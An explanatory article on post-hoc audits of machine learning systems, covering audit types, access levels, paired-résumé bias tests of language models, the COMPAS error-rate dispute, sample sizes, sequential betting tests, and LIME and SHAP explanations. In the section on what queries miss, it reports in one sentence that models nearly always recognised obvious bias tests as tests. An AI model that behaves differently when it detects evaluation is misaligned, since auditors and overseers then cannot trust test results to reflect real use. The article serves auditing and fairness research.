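# Post-hoc audits of machine learning systems and multi-level audits of large language models

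## What is a post-hoc audit?

A post-hoc audit is an audit of a machine learning system that already exists. The auditor examines the system's outputs, its internal workings, or the records of how it was made. Machine learning systems get their behavior from patterns in data rather than from rules written by a programmer, so even their builders often cannot predict what they will do in a particular case. Auditors can therefore learn much about a system only after it has been built.

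Suppose an employer uses a tool to rank job applicants. The employer uploads a job description and 400 résumés, the tool scores each résumé from 0 to 100, and a recruiter reads the top 40. The vendor says that the scores are accurate and that the tool treats men and women equally. A post-hoc audit would check both claims.

### Audits, benchmarks, explanations and certificates

An audit is a systematic, independent process of gathering evidence about a system or an organization, judging it against criteria and reporting the result. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, collected 341 academic papers on the subject. To count work as an audit, they required independence from the engineers, a specific target, stated expectations and the aim of holding someone to account. A team inside the vendor's company can qualify if it is separate enough from the people who built the tool.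 A study that trains a toy résumé ranker and measures its bias is not an audit, because it has no real target.

The same authors describe four stages, though not every audit goes through all of them. The auditor decides which harm to look for, chooses a standard, measures, and takes the findings to people who can act on them. For the ranking tool, the standard might be the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb for hiring that compares groups' selection rates. Suppose 250 of the 400 applicants are men and 150 are women, and the top 40 contains 30 men and 10 women. The selection rates are 12 percent for men and 6.7 percent for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For women it is 0.56, below the rule's minimum of 0.8. One vacancy is weak evidence, so a careful auditor would pool data from many before drawing a conclusion.

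A benchmark run is narrower than an audit. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that train the most capable models, uses "evaluation" for any such measurement and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true. An audit can include both. If the ranking tool agrees with expert recruiters on 83 percent of a test set, someone still has to decide whether that is good enough and whether the test set resembles the employer's applicants.

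An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output, for example that a two-year gap in employment lowered an applicant's score. It is not an audit, though an auditor may use it as evidence after checking that it is correct. Whether the gap should lower the score is a separate question.

Certification is a formal statement that someone or something meets a standard. It is often based on an audit, and the *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) from ISO, the international standards body, list the certification audit as one of several types. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers certifying individual auditors and the procedures they use, and accrediting the firms they work for, but leaves certifying AI products out of scope. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that it used a certified auditor even if nobody has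 certified the ranking tool.

### From account books to algorithms

The word "audit" comes from the Latin for a hearing, and in Roman times it referred to the official examination of spoken accounts. Modern financial auditing dates from a British law of 1844, the Joint Stock Companies Act, under which company directors had to give investors audited financial statements. Until the 1980s auditors mostly checked past transactions against a fixed baseline, but after that they also looked for risks in how companies worked.

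Social scientists use "audit" differently, to mean a field experiment that detects discrimination. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace the practice to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers worked together to gather evidence on race relations. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large in-person audits that demonstrated discrimination against Black tenants and homebuyers across the country. Later researchers conducted audits by mail. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent four fictitious résumés in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, varying the names. Résumés with white-sounding names drew about 50 percent more callbacks than similar ones with Black-sounding names.

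Such experiments rigorously test a small part of the process, which Vecchione and colleagues call a "thin slice". They cite a review of more than 100 hiring audits, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. The review found substantial further discrimination after the callback, the stage at which most of the audits ended. An audit of the ranking tool alone could similarly miss later discrimination, since the recruiter who reads the top 40 may introduce a bias that the ranking lacked.

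*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) applied the experiment to software, and researchers usually date the field of algorithm auditing from this paper. It opens with SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines developed with IBM. Travel agents noticed that SABRE often listed an American Airlines flight first, even when it was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that this preference was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 the regulator required the airline to disclose the sorting criteria to anyone who asked.

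Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for internet platforms, because nobody writes a line of code that amounts to "if the user is not white, discriminate", and what an algorithm does depends heavily on its input data. They set out five audit designs: reading the code, collecting what ordinary users see, sending automated requests to a site ("scraping"), using a program to run fake accounts ("sock puppets"), and recruiting real people as testers. They preferred the last, partly because scraping and sock puppets seemed to risk breaking American law on computer misuse.

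The housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an algorithm audit usually investigates a single company. The paper predicted organized corporate opposition to such audits. Software is easier to test, though, because an auditor can easily query an AI system over and over, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes is hardly possible with a firm's human hiring practices.

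### Before and after release

"Post-hoc" and "ex-post" both mean roughly "after the fact", but a post-hoc audit takes place after the system is built, and an ex-post audit takes place after it is deployed. Suppose the vendor finishes the ranking tool in March and the employer starts using it in June. An audit in April is post-hoc, and it is also ex-ante, meaning before deployment. An audit in September is both post-hoc and ex-post. A review of the design plans the previous autumn would have been only ex-ante, because the tool didn't exist yet.

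The April audit can prevent harm, because the tool has not yet scored any applicants, but it cannot observe real use. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that many of the most consequential behaviors appear only in real use, as the data shifts, users adjust to the outputs, and people find purposes that nobody tested. Applicants might learn which words raise their scores, or the employer might start ranking warehouse workers with a tool that the vendor tested on accountants. The September audit can catch these problems, but by then some people have already lost a job they should have had. The vendor must also repair a product that customers are using, which usually leaves no time to retrain the whole model.

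An ex-post audit may be done once or continuously. According to *Auditing large language models* (2023), most existing procedures were snapshots, done once or at regular intervals. An employer learns little from a September snapshot about the version that the vendor ships in October. Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to treat auditing as a statistical problem, in which they set a limit, such as an impact ratio of 0.8, and keep estimating the risk that the live system has crossed it. They offer this as a research program, and one difficulty they name is that the true outcomes may arrive late or never. For example, an employer does not find out how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

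### Who audits, and against what

An internal auditor belongs to the auditee, the company or body whose system or practices are under examination, and an external auditor does not. ISO divides audits further into first-party (internal), second-party (by a customer or another interested party) and third-party (for certification or to satisfy a law). The employer checking on its vendor would be a second party. Birhane and colleagues count anyone with a contract with the auditee as internal, even the "independent auditors" that EU law requires for large online platforms. This makes some sense, because a firm that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. But it groups an outside firm with the vendor's own staff, whose jobs depend entirely on the vendor. It is more usual to call the hired firm external and then ask who pays it.

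A post-hoc audit can be done with or without the auditee's cooperation. In an adversarial audit, the auditor works without the vendor's help or permission, as when a journalist sends the ranking tool a thousand résumés through an ordinary customer account. In a collaborative audit, the vendor opens its systems to the auditor and explains them. Collaboration produces better evidence, but it also gives the auditee a chance to influence the auditor. Adversarial auditors stay independent but have trouble getting information, and they risk retaliation and attacks on their methods once they publish.

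Audits also differ in how much the auditor knows at the start about what to look for. A compliance audit tests the tool against a fixed rule or standard, such as the four-fifths rule. A risk audit is an open-ended search for ways the tool could cause harm. The auditor might find that scanned résumés score close to zero because the software cannot read them, a fault that no hiring rule covers.

The result of a compliance audit depends heavily on the choice of rule, even though this kind of audit sounds like the more objective of the two. COMPAS is a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organization ProPublica found a higher rate of false positives, people rated as likely to reoffend who did not, among Black defendants. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score went with about the same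 rate of reoffending in each group. Vadlamani and colleagues report that an auditing tool could confirm both claims, each under its own definition of fairness. More data would not have settled the dispute, so an auditor has to say which criterion applies, and why, before measuring anything.

Large language models (LLMs) make these methods harder to apply. An LLM learns to continue text by training on an enormous body of writing. One company pre-trains it as a general-purpose model, and many others then adapt it, through further training or written instructions, for uses the first company may never hear about. If the ranking tool runs on an LLM, its vendor may know little about the text that shaped the scores, and the LLM's developer may not know that anyone ranks job applicants with it. Auditors are used to systems with one maker and one purpose, so some proposals now divide LLM audits into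 audits of the developer, the model and its applications.

### What the auditor can see

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. The auditor can, for example, submit pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare this kind of audit to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts.

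Gray-box access also lets an auditor see some of a system's inner workings, such as output probabilities or reasoning traces, the intermediate text that some models produce before an answer. For example, two applicants may both receive a score of 70 even though the model assigned more probability to higher scores than to lower ones for one applicant, and the reverse for the other. An auditor who sees only the scores would miss this difference.

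White-box access lets the auditor run the model and inspect its weights, the numbers set during training, and its activations, the values it computes as it processes an input. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), auditors can then search for failures by calculation instead of guesswork, study the mechanism behind a behavior, and train the model a little further to check for dormant harmful abilities. In the hiring case, they could look for signs that the model infers an applicant's sex from a résumé that omits it, and then test whether the inference changes the score.

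Organizational access covers documents, decision records, training information and staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists board minutes, approval emails and employee interviews among these sources. An auditor of the ranking tool could ask whether the vendor trained it on an employer's past hiring decisions and, if an early test went badly, who approved the release. But the same training data can produce a discriminatory tool or a fair one, as Cen and colleagues note, so an auditor cannot tell from the data alone which one the vendor built.

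Authors define these kinds of access differently. Casper and colleagues class training data and documentation as "outside-the-box" access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* classes training data as white-box access. Readers may therefore want to ask what the auditors saw when a company announces a white-box audit. The clearest usage reserves "white-box" for access to the model itself and "organizational" for access to documents and people.

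In practice, an auditor's access tends to depend on their relationship to the company. Vadlamani and colleagues associate internal teams with white-box access, trusted outside firms with gray-box access, and independent researchers and users with black-box access; regulators fall between gray and white. According to the UK government, companies' reasons for limiting access include commercial confidentiality, pressure to deliver products, and fear that sharing too much will weaken security.

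Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs, but the two best-known positions are compatible. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. Casper and colleagues say that black-box access is not enough, because there are far too many possible inputs to try and the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. Paired résumés can show that the ranking tool marks women down, more directly than any document could. But even if a thousand pairs show no difference, the tool may still mark women down on a kind of résumé that the auditor didn't test.

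## What can an auditor learn by querying a system?

An auditor with black-box access can see how a system treats the inputs they send it. That is often enough to test a company's claims, including the résumé vendor's claim that its tool treats men and women equally. How useful the results are depends on which inputs the auditor chooses, how they measure fairness and how many queries they make.

### From a claim to a measurement

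The auditor first defines the claim in measurable terms. Equal treatment could mean that the ranking tool selects the same share of men as of women, that it makes errors at the same rate for both, or that a woman's score would stay the same if her résumé carried a man's name. A tool can meet one of these standards and fail another.

The auditor then builds the inputs and submits them under fixed conditions, recording the date, the version of the tool and the exact text sent. Next, the auditor measures the gap between the outputs for different groups and estimates the error in that measurement, because some difference will appear by chance even if the tool is fair.

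Most of the skill goes into the inputs, and how to build them depends mainly on whether anyone knows the correct output.

### Test sets with known answers

If the correct output is a matter of fact, the auditor can collect cases, label each one with the right answer and count the system's mistakes in each group. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) did this for three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The photo collections that researchers used for testing at the time were mostly of light-skinned people (80 percent of one and 86 percent of another), so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each person's sex from names, titles and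 appearance. For skin type, they used a six-point scale, split into a lighter and a darker half, and a dermatologist made the final decision on each label.

The programs were right about 88 to 94 percent of the people overall. The error rates by group were much less even:

| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
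| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The test set contained about 270 darker-skinned women, so IBM's 34.7 percent error rate for them has a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way. Chance cannot explain a gap that large. Photo quality might have explained it, since the European portraits tended to be sharper, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose parliament had consistent photographs and members of many skin types. There, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and no one in the other groups.

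### Pairs that differ in one attribute

Nobody knows the correct score for a résumé, but an auditor can still test a system for discrimination by submitting the same résumé twice under different names, since two applicants with identical records should get the same result. Social scientists used this design in experiments on human employers, and it has become the usual way to test LLMs.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran it on 14 models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level American jobs and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, which made 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model played a hiring manager who saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

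The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. It advanced only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favor of white names. Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine favored Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no significant gap. Most of the newer models also favored women over men.

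A second audit found even less. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, varied names on job applications, credit files and emergency-room cases and sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. But being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a rank, at least as much as any effect of race they measured on rankings. An auditor who always listed the white-named candidate first could have mistaken this effect for racial bias.

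These results suggest that a name alone now has little effect on most leading models' yes-or-no hiring decisions, but the models may still be biased in other outputs. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LLMs rated women as more qualified than men with identical résumés and were up to three times as likely to hire the women, but recommended paying them less. An auditor who tested only hiring decisions would have missed the pay gap and might even have concluded that the models favored women overall.

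Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, also found a pay gap. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They then asked five models, most of them older, to estimate a salary while acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent.

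But the women's résumés also used words such as "empathetic", and the men's used words such as "decisive", as real descriptions of applicants often do. So the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns in 300 résumés. Masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations they tested. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. Pairs that differ in several ways resemble real applicants more closely, but the auditor then needs another experiment to learn which difference mattered.

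Names are also a weak signal of identity. Models react more strongly to dialect, which is a richer signal. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, took 350 Wikipedia articles in seven German dialects and made a standard German version of each. They showed ten models a passage from each of two writers and asked, for example, which writer should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker. On a scale where 0 means no pattern and 1 means the model always follows the stereotype, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on decisions about education, which means it gave the dialect writer the less educated role about 95 times in 100. The task forced the model to choose, so even a mild preference could produce a high score.

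To test whether the models were only reacting to unfamiliar spelling, Bui and colleagues garbled about half the words in the standard German texts and measured the models' associations again. For every trait except friendliness, the models associated the stereotype more strongly with dialect than with garbled text. Auditors who test the effect of names can include a similar control by varying something harmless, such as a hobby, and measuring how much the output changes.

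A pair of texts is useful only if the two match in everything but the feature being tested. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version written by a paid online worker. They found more bias when a model compared the two versions directly than when it rated each alone. However, *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) argues that auditors should not use this collection for such tests, because the pairs do not seem to measure what auditors intend. If a worker changed a tweet's tone as well as its dialect, a model could reasonably rate the two versions differently.

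### Simulated users

Some systems respond to a person's history or location as well as to their current input. A shopping site may set prices by postal code, and a job site may choose advertisements based on past clicks. To audit such a system, a researcher can create accounts that differ in one attribute, have a program make the same visits from each, and record what each account sees. The researcher also needs several identical accounts, because sites change their pages constantly and run experiments on their visitors. If two identical accounts see different prices, a price difference between a rich and a poor neighborhood may not be due to location.

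Most outside auditors have used simpler methods. Paudel (2022), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, summarizes Jack Bandy's review of 62 audits of public-facing algorithms. Twenty-five of them examined search engines, and most collected data by direct scraping. Simulated accounts take more work, and they behave like the users the auditor imagines, who may have little in common with the site's real users.

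### Selection rates and error rates

A paired test shows whether the ranking tool ranks an applicant differently because of a woman's name. It cannot show whether the tool selects fewer women for some other reason, such as a penalty for career breaks, which women take more often. To detect that, the auditor has to run real applicants through the tool and compare how often it selects women and men.

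The simplest measure is the impact ratio. If the tool selects 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80, which just passes the four-fifths rule. New York City's bias audit law also uses impact ratios, though it sets no minimum.

The ratio is easy to compute but depends heavily on how selective the employer is. GPT-3.5-turbo produced a gap of 2.12 points. If a model with that gap advanced 50 percent of white-named applicants, the ratio for Black-named applicants would be 0.96, which passes comfortably. If it advanced only 10 percent, the ratio would be 0.79, which fails. The ratio can also be high when rejection rates differ greatly. A tool that accepts 98 percent of men and 90 percent of women has a ratio of 0.92 but rejects women five times as often as men.

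The rule comes from guidelines that four American federal agencies adopted in 1978, and its official standing is now in doubt. In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on disparate impact, meaning unequal results from a neutral-looking practice, are unconstitutional. The commission plans to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines, and the National Law Review reported that the final decision was projected for November 2026. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers would still be liable for disparate impact without the guidelines. Auditors can keep using the ratio as a measurement even if the threshold loses its official standing.

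An auditor who eventually learns the true outcomes can calculate error rates, which, unlike selection rates, take into account whether the system was right. The false positive rate is the share of people without some trait whom the system flags as having it. The false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom the system misses. An auditor who wants equal error rates compares both rates between groups.

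### Why COMPAS was both fair and unfair

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) compares error rates for COMPAS, a risk score that courts use. ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records. They counted a person as reoffending if police arrested and jailed them for a new crime within two years, and they treated any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending.

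| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 805 of 1,795 as higher risk, a false positive rate of 45 percent. For white defendants the rate was 349 of 1,488, or 23 percent. The false negative rate was lower for Black defendants, at 28 percent, than for white defendants, at 48 percent.

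The developer, Northpointe, started with the defendants whom the score rated higher risk. Among them, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. This share is called the positive predictive value (PPV), and a score has predictive parity if its PPV is the same for each group. By that standard, COMPAS treated the groups about equally, since a higher-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both.

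Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two sides could both be right. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the Broward County data, p was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If the score were redesigned so that both groups had a PPV of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 35 percent, the formula would give a false positive rate of 45 percent for Black defendants and 28 percent for white defendants. Making the false positive rates equal would require the groups to differ in either PPV or false negative rate. Every imperfect score has this trade-off when the groups reoffend at different rates, unless it never flags anyone wrongly.

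People still disagree about which measure to give up when they conflict. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason to doubt this measure is that the rate depends on who is in the group. If a larger share of one group has a long criminal record, a larger share of its non-reoffenders will get high risk scores, even if people with the same record get the same score.

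Chouldechova works out how harsher penalties for higher-risk ratings would affect people who would not have reoffended. If a higher-risk rating meant 30 extra days in jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about 13 extra days on average, and white defendants who did not reoffend would serve about 7. For an auditor concerned with wrongful detention, that difference matters more than predictive parity.

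*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing mistake in ProPublica's data had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. The mistake affected the PPV but changed the false positive and false negative rates little, so ProPublica's main finding still held. A deeper problem is that the data record arrests, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the racial difference in recorded reoffending is partly due to policing, and no calculation on these data can show how much.

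### How many cases are enough

In the imaginary vacancy with 400 applicants, the gap in selection rates is not statistically significant by the usual convention, even though the impact ratio of 0.56 looks like strong evidence of bias. A fair tool would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 9 percent of the time, and the convention requires a figure below 5 percent.

Before collecting data, an auditor can work out how many cases the audit needs. The answer depends on the significance level and on the power, which is the chance of detecting a gap that really exists. For 5 percent significance and 80 percent power, the number of cases needed in each group is about

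n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. For rates of 0.50 and 0.40, the bracket is 0.49 and the squared difference is 0.01, which gives about 385 cases per group. For rates of 0.50 and 0.48, the squared difference falls to 0.0004 and the answer rises to about 9,800. A gap one fifth the size takes about 25 times as many cases, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

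Pairing makes an audit much more efficient. Gao and colleagues' gap of 2.12 points had a margin of error of only 0.3 points either way, because differences between jobs and between work histories cancel out within each pair. With 24,024 unrelated applicants of each race and a callback rate near one half, the margin would have been about 0.9 points, and matching the paired design's precision would have taken more than eight times as many applicants.

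A large number of queries can still amount to a small sample. Vohra and Ravikiran sent tens of thousands of requests but based them on only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision. An auditor who asks about the same résumé a thousand times learns a lot about that résumé but little about others. Testing many groups can also produce false alarms. At the 5 percent level, 36 comparisons on a perfectly fair system would give nearly two on average, so auditors should demand stronger evidence for each comparison.

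An auditor who finds no gap still has to show that the audit could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in their triage data and checked whether their method recovered them. It measured a large gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish the smallest gaps from zero. A report of "no significant bias" is of little use unless it also states the smallest bias the audit could have detected.

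### Auditing by betting

The sample-size formula applies when the auditor fixes the number of cases in advance and looks at the result once. An employer who monitors a live tool wants to check every week and act as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Doing this with an ordinary test is a mistake because each check adds another chance of a false alarm, and an auditor who keeps checking will eventually find a "significant" gap in a fair system.

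Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a solution. The auditor starts with one imaginary dollar and bets that the tool is unfair. Each round brings the tool's decisions on one man and one woman, which count as 1 for selection and 0 for rejection. The auditor's wealth changes by the rule

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × difference)

where the difference is the man's result minus the woman's. The auditor sets the stake λ before seeing the result, and can make it negative to bet that the tool favors women.

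Suppose λ is 0.2. If the tool selects the man and rejects the woman, the auditor's wealth grows by 20 percent. If it does the reverse, the wealth shrinks by 20 percent, and if it treats both alike, the wealth stays the same. When the selection rates are equal, gains and losses are equally likely, so the auditor breaks even on average. When the tool favors men, gains are more common and the wealth tends to grow.

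The auditor declares the tool unfair when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 0.05, the target is 20 dollars. The auditor can check after every round and stop at any time, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole audit is still at most 5 percent. This is because no stopping rule can make a fair game profitable. If the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars in a fair game were more than 1 in 20, a gambler could quit on reaching that amount and have an expected return of more than the original dollar.

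The auditor's success depends heavily on the size of the stake. If the tool selects 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, an auditor who stakes 0.2 each time gains about 1 percent per round and typically needs about 300 rounds to reach 20 dollars. An auditor who stakes 0.5 will probably go broke, even though the tool is unfair, because the losses are too large. Nobody knows the best stake in advance, so Chugg and colleagues use a formula that adjusts it after each round based on past results. Learning the stake this way takes some extra rounds.

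Experiments on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance compared the betting method with repeated ordinary tests. Without a correction for repeated looks, the ordinary tests produced far too many false alarms. The correction reduced false alarms but made the tests slower than betting to detect real unfairness. The betting method can also detect when a fair model becomes unfair after an update, although it may miss a problem that lasts only a short time. An auditor who thinks tiny gaps are harmless can test whether the gap exceeds a chosen tolerance instead of whether it is exactly zero. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) extends the approach to many streams of data, such as one for each employer that uses the tool.

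### What queries miss

Queries are poor at finding rare failures. Suppose the ranking tool gives a wildly wrong score to 1 résumé in 10,000. An auditor who tests 1,000 typical résumés has a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need to test about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If 1,000 queries turn up no failures, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean 3,000 wrong scores a year for a tool that scores a million applicants annually.

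Choosing inputs cleverly can help, but only with failures that the auditor has thought to look for. Ten attributes with five possible values each make almost 10 million combinations, and a résumé contains far more attributes than that. Some software searches for affected groups automatically. Singh's *Fighting the Fair Fight* describes FairTest, which repeatedly splits the people in a dataset into smaller groups, looks for groups with a larger gap than the whole, and then checks its findings on fresh data. In a simulation of a store's pricing, FairTest found little difference between rich and poor overall. Among white Californians, though, 8 percent of those with low incomes got the high price, compared with 4 percent of those with high incomes. FairTest can detect only large gaps in small groups, because they contain few cases, and it cannot split people by an attribute that nobody recorded.

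An auditor also cannot assume that a system will behave in use as it did during testing. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, for example, the models nearly always identified obvious bias tests as tests.

Finally, queries give an auditor only limited evidence about causes. By changing one part of an input at a time, Keita and colleagues could show that wording raised a salary estimate more consistently than a name did. They could not show how a model came to give higher estimates for "decisive" than for "empathetic". Gao and colleagues suspect that newer training methods reversed the racial gap they found in GPT-3.5-turbo, but they could not confirm this from the models' answers alone. Similarly, Buolamwini and Gebru could not tell whether darker skin caused the errors directly or went along with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training photographs, which the companies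 had not described.

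## What do post-hoc explanations show?

When an auditor asks why a system gave someone a low score, the vendor can often provide a chart of the factors that counted for and against the person, or a sentence such as "with a higher income, you would have been approved". Software generates these post-hoc explanations from a finished model, usually by querying it many times and summarizing the results. They use the same kind of evidence as a black-box audit, except that whoever runs the software chooses the queries.

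### Approximating the model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains one output by fitting a simple model to the way the complicated one behaves nearby. To explain a résumé's score, LIME makes many copies of the résumé with random words deleted and has the tool score each one. It then fits a linear model, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up, by minimizing the sum over all copies z of

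π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the tool's score, g(z) is the linear model's score, and π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original. A cap on the number of words keeps the result readable. The words that remain, with their weights, are the explanation.

LIME can expose faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to sort online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism", and it classified 94 percent of the held-out test posts correctly. But when they used LIME to explain one of its decisions, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. An auditor could confirm the fault by deleting such words and running the posts through the program again.

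A LIME explanation holds only near the case it explains, and Poland (2022) points out in *The Right Tool for the Job* that this region has no well-defined boundary. LIME's linear model may also fit badly if the tool's behavior changes sharply from one altered copy of the case to the next. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the software can estimate how well the linear model fits, so an auditor can ask for that estimate with the explanation.

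### Dividing a score among its inputs

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the difference between one person's score and the average score among the features of that person's application. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the method from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. The share of feature i, called its attribution, is

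φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. The term v(S) is the model's expected score when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in that score when i becomes known too. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The attribution is therefore the average change in expected score when i becomes known, over all orderings of the features.

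Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 1 using only income and postcode. For one applicant, the expected score is 0.5 when neither feature is known, 0.6 when only income is known, 0.3 when only postcode is known, and 0.2 when both are known.

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 |
| Postcode first | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
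| Average (attribution) | 0 | −0.3 |

The attributions add up to −0.3, exactly the gap between the applicant's score and the average. Income changed the expected score in both orders, but the two effects canceled out, so a reader of the lender's chart would probably conclude, wrongly, that income played no part.

To see how a model could produce these numbers, suppose applicants have either high or low incomes and live in either postcode A or B, with a quarter of them in each combination. The applicant has a high income and lives in A.

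| | Postcode A | Postcode B |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Low income | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If this applicant's income were low, the score would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. In postcode B, a high income raises the score from 0.4 to 1.0. So a feature with an attribution of zero can still have a large effect on the score, and the lender's chart doesn't show that a high income lowers the score in one postcode and raises it in the other.

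The attributions also depend on the comparison group. If the lender compares the applicant only with other people in postcode A, the average score is 0.3, income gets −0.1 and postcode gets 0. Both charts are arithmetically correct, but an auditor looking for discrimination by neighborhood would draw opposite conclusions from them. A SHAP chart is hard to interpret unless it states the comparison group.

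Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so SHAP programs usually estimate the attributions from a sample of them. Many also assume that the features are independent, which Lundberg and Lee list as an optional simplification. If nearly everyone in postcode A has a low income, a program that makes this assumption will still run the model on many hypothetical high earners there, and the attributions will partly reflect the model's scores for people who are rare in reality.

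### Can an attribution predict the effect of a change?

Auditors often want to know how a model would respond to a change, such as a higher income or a different postcode. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2024) proves that some popular attribution methods cannot be relied on to answer this. The result covers methods that are both complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method common for neural networks. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap between the model's output and a baseline. It is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

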